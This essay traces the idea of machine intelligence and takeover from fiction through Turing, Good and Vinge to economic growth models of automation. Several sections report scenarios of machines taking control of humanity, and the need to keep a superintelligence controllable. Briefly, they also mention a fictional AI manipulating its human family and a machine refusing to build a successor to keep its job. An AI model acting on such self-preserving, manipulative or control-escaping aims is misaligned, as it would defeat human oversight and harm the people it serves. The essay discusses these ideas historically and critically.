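On a voyage to another star, Sirhan's mother, Amber, sees where this might lead when she finds the remains of civilizations whose companies apparently outlived them and use conscious minds as money. She warns that algorithms for allocating resources will "reallocate you" if you don't get out of their way. Canavan sees a parallel in high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares faster than any person can follow. The parallel holds for speed but not for ownership, because people own the trading programs and collect the profits, whereas in *Accelerando* companies run by software own themselves.

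Marszalski calls the book dystopian, while the forum post's title calls its future "reasonably nice". The book has support for both views. The machines don't set out to exterminate anybody, and at first they leave Earth alone as a kind of historic monument. But Canavan notes that they eventually consume it too, and that the remaining humans flee to the edge of the solar system.

### Do people keep an economic role?

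In Asimov's world, the Machines have taken over planning, but people still dig canals and run factories, and the Tropic Region is short of workers. One reason is that campaigners against unfair competition have kept robots out of ordinary jobs. Another is that people know things they can't put into words. Experienced buyers grade cotton by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, and since they can't explain their judgment, nobody can feed it to a Machine. This second reason is weaker now, because a modern AI system can learn to imitate such judgments from thousands of graded samples without anyone stating the rules.

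People in Banks's Culture have plenty to do but no economic role in the strict sense, since output would hardly change if they all stopped. They live well because the Minds like having them around and there is more than enough for everyone. Stross's people still do business with each other, and Sirhan even looks forward to his mother's bankruptcy. But they have no role in the main economy, because they are too slow for it and can't speed up without ceasing to be themselves. The machines also want the matter and energy that people live on.

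So people can lose their economic role and still do well, if the machines or their owners provide for them. The machines' greater intelligence doesn't determine whether this happens. Banks's Minds are at least as far beyond people as the traders of Economics 2.0, but the two differ in what they want and how much of the available matter they use.

In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) took a gloomier view of work and thought it very likely that "plenty of unpleasant jobs" would remain for creatures of about human intelligence. He listed this under nightmares, next to the way people treat animals, and pointed to his story "The Cookie Monster", in which office workers discover that they are software copies. Such workers keep an economic role because they are cheap and useful, but they would be better off without one.

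### How to write about a greater mind

Vinge ran into the main difficulty of writing such fiction in the 1960s, when he sent the editor John W. Campbell a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. Chiang recounts that Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

An author can easily say that a character is cleverer than any human, but still has to invent the character's thoughts, so the character's plans are limited to those a human can work out. The author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, and can make the character's guesses turn out to be right. These techniques are enough to portray a very quick and lucky human, but they don't show what a different kind of mind would think.

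Beresford avoided the problem by having Victor die before he does much. According to Chiang, several later stories, including *Odd John*, use the same solution. These deaths are convenient for the storyteller, so they are poor evidence that great intelligence is self-destructive. The same caution applies to Golem's silence and the empty Earth of *Marooned in Realtime*, because both also spare the author from describing what comes next.

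Asimov's Machines say almost nothing. Readers see only delayed canals and surplus steel, and must rely on Calvin's guesses about the reasons. Jones gives Colossus an easily understood goal, preventing war, so only its methods need to be superhuman. Lem takes a greater risk by writing Golem's lectures in full. To protect himself, he has Golem explain that it is simplifying its thoughts for a human audience, so readers can blame any weakness in the lectures on themselves. In "True Names", Vinge makes his hackers superhuman only briefly, and afterwards they lose most of what they understood.

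Vinge noted in 2005 that many writers of science-based fiction felt obliged to deal with superhuman intelligence, if only to explain why they kept it "at least partially offstage". Banks shows his Minds directly but makes them talk like witty, opinionated people, and he usually follows humans who work at the Culture's borders. Vinge considered *Accelerando* one of the most interesting attempts at the "nearly impossible" task of writing about characters passing beyond human understanding. In it, Stross covers the largest changes in short news bulletins and otherwise follows a family that is falling behind. Its members live for decades with a robotic cat, Aineko, and learn only near the end that the cat has been manipulating them all along.

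## How the idea passed into science and economics

Most of the scenario appeared in fiction before it appeared in scientific papers, but that doesn't prove that scientists took it from fiction. Two people can have the same idea independently, particularly when both are thinking about the same machines. A story's influence on a later paper is documented only if an author names the story or otherwise acknowledges drawing on it.

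### Butler and Turing

The earliest documented link runs from Samuel Butler to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Turing listed the chapters about machines from Butler's *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A year later he said in a lecture that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes both remarks in a timeline of the subject but omits the end of the second, where Turing said that Butler had described such a takeover in *Erewhon*.

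Turing took the outcome from Butler but gave his own reasons for it. He expected machines to learn from experience, and pointed out that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from 1951, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

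### Good's papers of 1959 and 1962

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German naval codes during the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured on artificial neural networks at IBM, which printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Near the end he remarked that once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he said. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work".

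Good believed this could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people. He also expected the change to be abrupt, because an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a "critical size". He therefore favored research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between roughly 1972 and 1988.

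In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the steps in more detail. He wrote that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost just a small percentage more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

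Good also thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because they would cause problems themselves. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the cheap robots they designed would cause unemployment. He wanted a single machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to connect themselves together, which he called "a possible route to world government". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

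An editor of the book objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. In the next piece, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

Good's advisory machines closely resemble the planners in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In both cases, engineers use each machine to design the next. In 1932, Campbell had already written about machines designing ever more intelligent successors. But Good cited no fiction in 1959 or 1962, and he traced the word "explosive" to his own 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer D. R. Hartree. He cited Turing's 1950 article for its test of whether a machine can think, so he had probably seen its reference to *Erewhon*. The link from fiction to Good's explosion is therefore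 only a resemblance. Four years before Jones published *Colossus*, Good had the idea of the two superpowers' computers joining up, but there is no evidence that Jones had read him.

### The argument of 1965

Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument takes up only a few sentences, and it goes as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
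2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

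The definition doesn't establish that anyone can build such a machine. Good argued for that in reply to the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless when it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the figure.

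The definition alone also doesn't imply that the machine could design something better than itself, since it only has to be better than people. But if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is itself. The definition compares the machine with one person at a time, however, and designing it might take thousands of people building on decades of earlier work. A single machine might be cleverer than any of them and still be slower than all of them together, in which case its owner would have to run many copies.

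Good's argument is weakest where he says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half as large as the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and so on, and none ever reaches 120. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but there is no explosion. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast and that each generation not take much longer than the last, and Good assumed both without saying so.

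The proviso about docility has a similar problem, because people would be relying on the machine's own advice about how to control it. Good did not develop the point, but he took the danger seriously. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm instead of good. One of the bad possibilities he mentioned was that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

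Right after his sentence about the last invention, Good wrote that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". So he knew that science fiction writers had already made the point, but he didn't say that he got the idea from them. He cited only his own texts of 1951, 1959 and 1962 for the intelligence explosion.

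Good did use one story, which he didn't name, about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He had answered the same objection in 1962 without mentioning a story. Fiction therefore gave him at least an example of an objection, which is its only documented influence on his argument. Good later influenced fiction when the director Stanley Kubrick consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

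### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Historians of the idea often start with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on the design of early computers. Their evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

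In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function's values approach no limit, not even infinity. As a metaphor, it suggests that the future becomes impossible to extrapolate, which is different from fast growth.

The sentence is weak evidence. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he didn't say when the conversation took place or which of them chose the word. On December 30, 1957, he sent a draft of the obituary to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and explained in a letter that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The remark is also about technology in general. Ulam mentioned neither intelligent machines nor fiction, so it has little in common with the stories beyond the sense of an approaching break.

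There is also no good evidence that Vinge took the word "singularity" from von Neumann. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said that he first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982 and looked for precursors when he wrote his 1993 essay. He added that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because Vinge saw the creation of something smarter than people as the fundamental cause.

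### Vinge's essay for NASA

Vinge is the clearest case of an idea passing from fiction into science, because he was both a novelist and a professor of computer science and mathematics. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he later called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he said that the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

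Ten years later he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center. He described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that such an intelligence would greatly speed up progress and would probably create still greater intelligences, in less and less time.

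Vinge thought science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the effects of approaching superhuman intelligence. Those who tried to work out realistically what technology would do "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable beings millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to them soon. Vinge's account is better evidence of the writers' difficulties than of what will happen, because a writer who can't imagine what comes next may have run into a real limit or may only have assumed that superhuman minds are on the way.

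Nine of the thirty items in Vinge's list of sources are stories or novels, including two of his own. He used them mostly as illustrations. For example, he used Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983) to show the whole change taking place within hours. In notes for his 2005 talk, Vinge again paired Good's paper with a novel, Hannes Alfvén's *The End of Man?*, as guides to a future in which AI research succeeds.

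Vinge didn't accept Asimov's fictional idea of making robots safe by building rules into their minds. He objected that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous ones. He also expected competition to defeat any ban, since a country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Butler's Erewhonian scholar had made much the same argument about manufacturers, but Vinge didn't cite him.

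He based his forecast on the remarkably steady progress of computer hardware over the previous decades. Within thirty years, he wrote, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years already, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in practically every field, but 2030 has not yet passed. Good's dates of 1978 and 2000 both have. These failures suggest that the forecasters were poor judges of timing, but they are much weaker evidence against the argument for an explosion, which doesn't include a date.

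Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Progress in hardware would level off early in the 21st century, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware. The result would be some very powerful computers that never "woke up".

On jobs, he predicted that automation would replace work at higher and higher levels, until only a small and shrinking elite did anything truly productive. His examples were programs for symbolic mathematics and engineering design. In the NASA version he wrote that "we are seeing" the predictions of true technological unemployment finally come true. He changed this to "we will see" in the version for *Whole Earth Review*, published that winter. The claim about the present was wrong, since unemployment in the United States was about 7 percent in 1993 and fell to about 4 percent by 2000. The claim about the future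 depends on the arrival of superhuman machines, so employment figures from the 1990s can't refute it.

Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, who had mentioned the extermination of people in 1959 and their redundancy in 1965. But Good treated keeping the machine under control mainly as a condition to be met, while Vinge argued that people probably couldn't do it.

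### Ricardo and Keynes

When Vinge wrote about "the predictions" of technological unemployment, he was using a term from economics. Economists had argued about machines and jobs long before Butler, without relying on novels.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first believed that machinery benefited everybody. He changed his mind in a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay for labor. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and has £13,000 left to employ them again.

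One year he sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left to pay for labor. He is as rich as before, but the money for wages has fallen by more than half, and many of the workers must lose their jobs. As long as the machine keeps up his £2,000 profit, he has no reason to mind that total output has fallen.

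Ricardo said he had made the change sudden to show the principle clearly. In practice, machines arrive gradually, and the owners' extra savings can create new demand for workers. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad. But in a letter to the economist J. R. McCulloch that June, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labor, and nobody could consume anything without owning capital. *R.U.R.*, which premiered a century later, centers on the same economic problem.

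Keynes was more cheerful in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930). He defined technological unemployment as unemployment caused by finding ways to save labor faster than new uses for it, and called it a temporary phase of adjustment. His optimism came from compound interest, since capital growing by 2 percent a year increases about seven and a half times in a century. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030, and that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy people's need to work. Their main problem would then be how to use their freedom. He expected many to find this hard, and even wrote of a general "nervous breakdown".

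Keynes's idle future resembles the one Čapek's Domin promises, but Keynes didn't derive it from fiction. Neither his account nor Ricardo's included machines that designed better machines. The worry about jobs and income therefore has respectable origins in economics, while the idea of machines that improve themselves came from outside the field. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote about intelligent machines and wages in the 1960s, but few economists took up the subject for decades afterward.

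### Economists discover the genre

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to bring the two lines of thought together in the 1990s. On a web page called *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he wrote that academics avoided the more distant future for fear of being mistaken for wishful thinkers, and so left it mostly to science fiction. In his view, the more careful science fiction writers and their circle got the physics and the computers about right but combined them with "laughable economic assumptions". He thought that professional economists, when they looked more than a few years ahead, ignored specific technologies and assumed that the economy would go on working much as it does now.

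Hanson proposed applying economic theory to "the sorts of assumptions typically explored in science fiction", and listed his own papers as examples. They included a 1994 paper on what would happen to wages if people could copy their minds into computers, and a 1998 model of growth with machine intelligence. His statement documents the influence of science fiction on this work. But he took only the questions from fiction. He worked out the answers with ordinary economic tools such as supply and demand, so anyone can check them without knowing the fiction.

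Other economists have kept more distance. In his study of the economic singularity, Nordhaus warned that his section on the idea's history would probably read like science fiction to anyone trained mainly in economics. He meant that the idea's reputation could keep economists from taking it seriously, and he went on to propose tests that used ordinary economic data.

In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) concluded that a singularity and the danger of human extinction from AI "are still science fiction", but thought that economists should study them anyway, as philosophers do. He based his doubts on the limits of existing AI systems rather than on the ideas' origins. These systems, he argued, maximized well-defined goals in narrow settings, or "small worlds", and so posed little threat of a runaway. That argument has weakened since November 2022, because AI agents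 now finish long software tasks.

### Does a fictional origin matter?

People who take the scenario seriously often seem embarrassed by its connection with fiction. The Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of an intelligence explosion, said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It dismissed the resentful robots of fiction and argued that the real danger was competition for resources. Critics use the connection with fiction to reject the whole scenario.

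A claim first made in a story can still be true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible. Wells also wrote about a time machine and a material that blocks gravity, but nobody has built either. Readers couldn't tell from the novels which of these inventions would work, and physicists had to find out by other means.

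An idea's fictional origin can still be a reason for caution if people believe the idea because of the story. Authors choose events because they are interesting, and a detailed plot can feel more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true as described. Ten novels about the same future are also not ten separate pieces of evidence, since their authors read each other. Someone who expects robots to revolt only because they do in *R.U.R.* should become less confident after noticing this.

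The objection has less force against the scenario as a whole, because its main arguments don't depend on the stories. Ricardo's numbers, for example, don't rely on anything in Čapek's play. Good's argument can fail if each improvement is harder to find than the last, but that depends on how research works, and the stories about Asimov's Machines and Butler's scholar provide no evidence about that.

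## Growth models in which machines replace labor

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that in his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". He also expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, quotes both predictions and doubts that they are compatible. He argues that productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything people do.

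The economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed Simon's book, feared that automation would lead to mass unemployment or to a glut of goods like the one in Pohl's "The Midas Plague". Simon replied in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that the problems of his generation and the next would be problems of scarcity. He projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. Income would thus double every twenty years, growing about 3.5 percent a year, which is fast but far from explosive.

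### Simon's factor-price argument

Simon's main argument was about wages and interest rates, the prices of labor and capital. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019), a blog post by the economist Joshua Gans, goes through the steps. The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or save as capital. Competition pushes the price of the good down to what it costs to make, so if the price is 1:

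w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the hourly wage, a is the hours of labor needed per unit of output, r is the interest rate and b is the capital needed per unit. The term 1 + r appears because owners get their capital back with interest.

Suppose $100 of output takes 4 hours of labor at $14.50 an hour and $40 of capital at 5 percent interest. Labor costs $58, and capital with interest costs $42. A new technique then needs only 2 hours of labor and the same capital. At the old wage the cost falls to $71, so firms expand and compete for workers. The number of workers is fixed, while savers supply as much capital as firms want at 5 percent. The wage therefore rises until the cost is back at $100, which happens at $29 an hour. If the invention halves the capital instead of the labor, workers still gain, but the wage rises only to $19.75.

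The one exception Simon saw was that wages could fall if new techniques needed so much extra capital that interest rates rose sharply. The economist Ben Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he and two colleagues had a model in which the result fails because savers do not supply unlimited capital at a constant interest rate.

Simon also thought that people would keep jobs even where computers were better at everything. In 1965 the sociologist Daniel Bell quoted Simon's example in The New York Review of Books, in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Employers would then have fewer bookkeepers per thousand employees and more stenographers. The example works as long as computers are scarce, because an hour of computer time is worth more when spent on arithmetic. If an employer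 can cheaply buy a second computer for the dictation, there is less reason to expect stenographers to keep their jobs.

Nordhaus accepts Simon's equation but considers it a mistake to assume, as Simon did, that capital's share of national income would stay roughly constant. Simon concluded from this assumption that almost all the gains would go to labor, but capital's share can rise if capital becomes more productive very quickly. Simon's equation also can't rule out an acceleration in output, because it relates wages to interest rates for a given technique and contains no growth rate.

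### Nordhaus's supply-side model

Nordhaus built a model with two inputs. One is information capital (K), meaning computers and software, and the other is labor (L), which here stands for every other input as well. The productivity of information capital (A) rises quickly. If A doubles, each machine does the work of two, so output depends on "effective capital", A times K:

Y = F(AK, L)

Each year people save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out. If labor grows at rate n and capital's share is α, output grows at the rate

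g(Y) = α × [g(A) + sY/K − δ] + (1 − α) × n

The term in square brackets is the growth of effective capital. Output growth is therefore an average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of labor, weighted by their shares. Effective capital grows much faster than labor, so it matters how the shares change, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

If σ is exactly 1, the weights never change, and growth settles at n plus α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A. With a capital share of 40 percent and machines that become 10 percent more productive each year, output grows at n plus 6.7 percent a year. This rate is high but steady, which is the kind of growth Simon's constant share implies.

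If σ is below 1, capital's share falls toward zero and output ends up growing only as fast as labor, so output per person stops rising. Computers keep improving at the same pace, but Nordhaus concludes that the improvements "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy". By then, people have more computing than they can use, while everything else is scarce.

If σ is above 1, capital's share rises toward 100 percent and labor drops out of the calculation. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, so growth is

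g(Y) = g(A) + sY/K − δ

The ratio Y/K now rises along with A, because each machine produces more every year. Suppose A grows by 10 percent a year, new investment initially adds 10 percent a year to the capital stock, and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year. Output then grows by 15 percent a year. About seven years later A has doubled, so investment adds 20 percent and output grows by 25 percent. The growth rate reaches 45 percent after another seven years and 85 percent after seven more. It has no upper limit but is finite at any given date.

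Trammell and Korinek point out that when σ is above 1, the economy can grow by accumulating machines alone, but growth accelerates only if the machines also improve. Otherwise it settles at a constant rate. They illustrate this with perfect substitutes, where A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If A rises, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

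### A hundred times as much machine capital

A small example shows how much σ matters. Economists often use a production function in which σ is constant:

Y = [½(AK)^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The two inputs have equal weights. Let both start at 1, so that output is 1 and capital's share is 50 percent. Now hold labor fixed and multiply effective capital by 100, and then by 10,000. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of AK times L.)

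| σ | Output with 100 times the capital | Capital's share | Output with 10,000 times the capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 2.00 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 16.7 | 72% | 652 | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, output can never more than double, however many machines the economy has, and the first hundredfold increase in machines achieves nearly all of that gain. At σ = 1.25, the first hundredfold increase multiplies output by 16.7, and the second multiplies it by 39 because capital's share of income is larger by then.

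The difference between a σ of 1 and a σ of 1.25 looks modest at first and becomes large only later. This makes it hard to tell which case applies, since Nordhaus found that estimates of σ for the United States cluster around 1.

Nordhaus also simulated the model over time. He held labor constant, let capital become 10 percent more productive each year, and set σ at 1.25. For decades growth looks fairly ordinary. After about 70 years it becomes extremely rapid, and by year 80 even wages are growing by 200 percent a year. Output growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for the economic singularity, roughly when capital's share passes 80 percent.

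The production function above helps explain the long delay. The ratio of capital's share to labor's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power ρ, and ρ is only 0.2 when σ is 1.25. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, that ratio has to increase sixfold, which requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776. If σ were 2, a factor of 36 would be enough. A lower starting share requires much more growth. For capital's share to rise from 10 to 80 percent when σ is 1.25, effective capital per worker would have to grow by a factor of about 60 million.

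The 70 years are therefore a poor guide to timing. The simulation is more useful as a warning that an economy can be on an accelerating path for two generations without looking unusual. It also assumes that σ is constant, but a machine that could do any job would presumably raise it.

### Baumol's cost disease

The American economist William Baumol studied what happens when productivity rises in some industries but not in others. His best-known example is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor from its five musicians. Audiences would object to a performance that used less. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into a "progressive" sector, such as manufacturing, and a stagnant one that includes live music, teaching and fine restaurants.

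Suppose that productivity in factories rises by 2 percent a year and that wages rise equally fast everywhere, because musicians could otherwise go and work in factories. Factory goods cost the same to make as before, since the productivity gains offset the higher wages. Concerts get 2 percent more expensive every year, because they still take as much labor as before. Economists call this the cost disease. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found the predicted pattern in American industry data for 1948 to 2001, when relative prices rose and relative output fell in sectors with little productivity growth.

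People may respond by going to fewer concerts. If they keep buying the same mix of concerts and factory goods, a growing share of workers has to move into the stagnant sector, and Baumol showed that growth then falls toward zero. If half of all workers start in each sector and factory productivity rises by 3 percent a year, output growth starts at 1.5 percent and falls to 0.55 percent after 50 years and 0.14 percent after a century.

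Faster technological progress raises growth only temporarily. If factory productivity rose by 30 percent a year, output growth would start at 15 percent but fall to 1.4 percent within a decade. Output could still at most double, as in the bakery whose staff spend half their time icing cakes, though it would approach that limit sooner.

This is a serious objection to explosive growth, but it depends on what belongs in the stagnant sector. Baumol thought that an activity's technological structure largely determined its sector. He argued that in teaching, labor is practically the product itself, and that parents would object to much larger classes. But he also noted that broadcasting and recording had produced close substitutes for live performance, with very large gains in productivity. AI tutors might do the same for some teaching. People who want a human teacher would still face rising prices,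 and the effect on growth would depend on how much of their income they spent on one.

The set of tasks that need people can also shrink continually. Trammell and Korinek describe a task-based model in which machines are plentiful and tasks are gross complements. At σ = 0.5, halving the number of tasks that only people can do quadruples output, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and half as many tasks limit output. Automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year would produce steady growth of about 2 percent, roughly what rich countries have had. Such an economy can automate for centuries without growth accelerating, and then speed up when it automates the last tasks.

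Nordhaus applied Baumol's mechanism in reverse to ask whether consumers could cause a jump in growth. In his example, people buy information goods, which get cheaper quickly, and handicrafts, which don't. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, handicrafts come to dominate spending, and growth slows to the rate of the handicraft sector. If it is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on information, and growth rises toward the rate of the information sector. Nordhaus calls the second case "Baumol's cost euphoria".

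Even then there is no singularity, because each of the two industries has a fixed rate of productivity growth and their average can't exceed the faster rate. The shift is also slow. Computers made up about 2 percent of consumption in 2000. Nordhaus calculated that with an elasticity of 1.25 and prices falling by 10 percent a year, their share would reach 2.6 percent after a decade, raising annual consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points.

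### Hanson's model

Computers have mostly made workers more valuable so far, but Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows that the same machines can also replace them. His model economy has many kinds of jobs, and doing one job better makes all the others more valuable. For example, a computer that does the accounts makes a salesperson more productive. Within a single job, though, a computer can replace a person outright.

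Computers start with the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. As they get cheaper they take over others, and people move to the jobs where their own advantage is greatest. Wages rise for a long time, because people still do most jobs and computers complement their work. Once computers do most jobs, the effect of replacing workers outweighs the effect of complementing them, and wages can eventually fall.

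The simplest version of Hanson's model has four inputs: labor, ordinary computers, all other capital, and a general level of technology. Labor can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. Nobody builds such machines while they cost more than they could earn. Once computer prices fall far enough, investors build as many of these machines as the economy can use.

He chose what he considered conservative numbers. Labor has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. These add up to less than 1, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines replace labor, growth is

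(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

After the change, the weight of labor moves from people to machines:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

In the model, the time world output takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months. The numerator of the growth formula increases fivefold because a quarter of production benefits from falling computer prices instead of depending on slow population growth. The denominator halves because people can reinvest output in labor as well as in other capital.

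Computers could replace workers quickly even if they took over jobs one at a time. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If computer prices keep halving every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in about four years.

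Much of the 45 percent comes from assuming that a complete machine worker gets cheaper as fast as computer hardware. That is plausible for office work, but a machine that replaces a plumber also needs a body, and motors and joints have not halved in price every two years. If machine workers became only 5 percent cheaper each year while ordinary computer prices continued to fall at their usual rate, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 13 percent, still three times the earlier rate.

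Hanson also considered jobs that only people can do, for instance because customers value being served by a real person. If such jobs keep a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In Baumol's model, a stagnant sector can halt growth. Human jobs do not halt it in Hanson's model because he combines jobs with an elasticity of 1, so enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same human jobs would eventually put a ceiling on output.

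### Paying for the machines

Machine workers also have to be cheap enough for an economy to build them quickly. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how cheap they must be for explosive growth, defined as more than 30 percent a year. They assumed no technological progress, only a workforce that people can enlarge by investing in it. They estimated that computing power equal to a human brain's cost about $15,000 at the time. If a machine worker costs that much, saving about 20 percent of output is enough for explosive growth, and many countries have saved that much.

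Their estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and, like Hanson's, leaves out the cost of a body. The result is sensitive to the cost of each machine worker. Under their formula, people would have to save about 46 percent of output at $50,000 per worker and all of it at $150,000.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for itself. They model "artificial labour", which does tasks as a worker does but which investors can own and add to, like capital. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which savings from the income of capital and artificial labor cover all the investment needed to continue automating. Before that point, automation depends partly on workers' savings, which very rapid automation can reduce by cutting wages. Further automation can strengthen breakaway even if it slightly lowers total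 output, because it moves income to the owners of machines, whose savings pay for more machines.

Trammell and Korinek argue that saving would not be an obstacle forever. If machines keep getting more productive, the return on investing in them keeps rising. Under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving then can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

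### Energy, land and materials

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) distinguishes inputs that people can accumulate, such as robots, computers and power plants, from inputs in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Once machines replace workers and labor is no longer scarce, the fixed inputs become the bottleneck, and long-run growth is slower than in a model without them.

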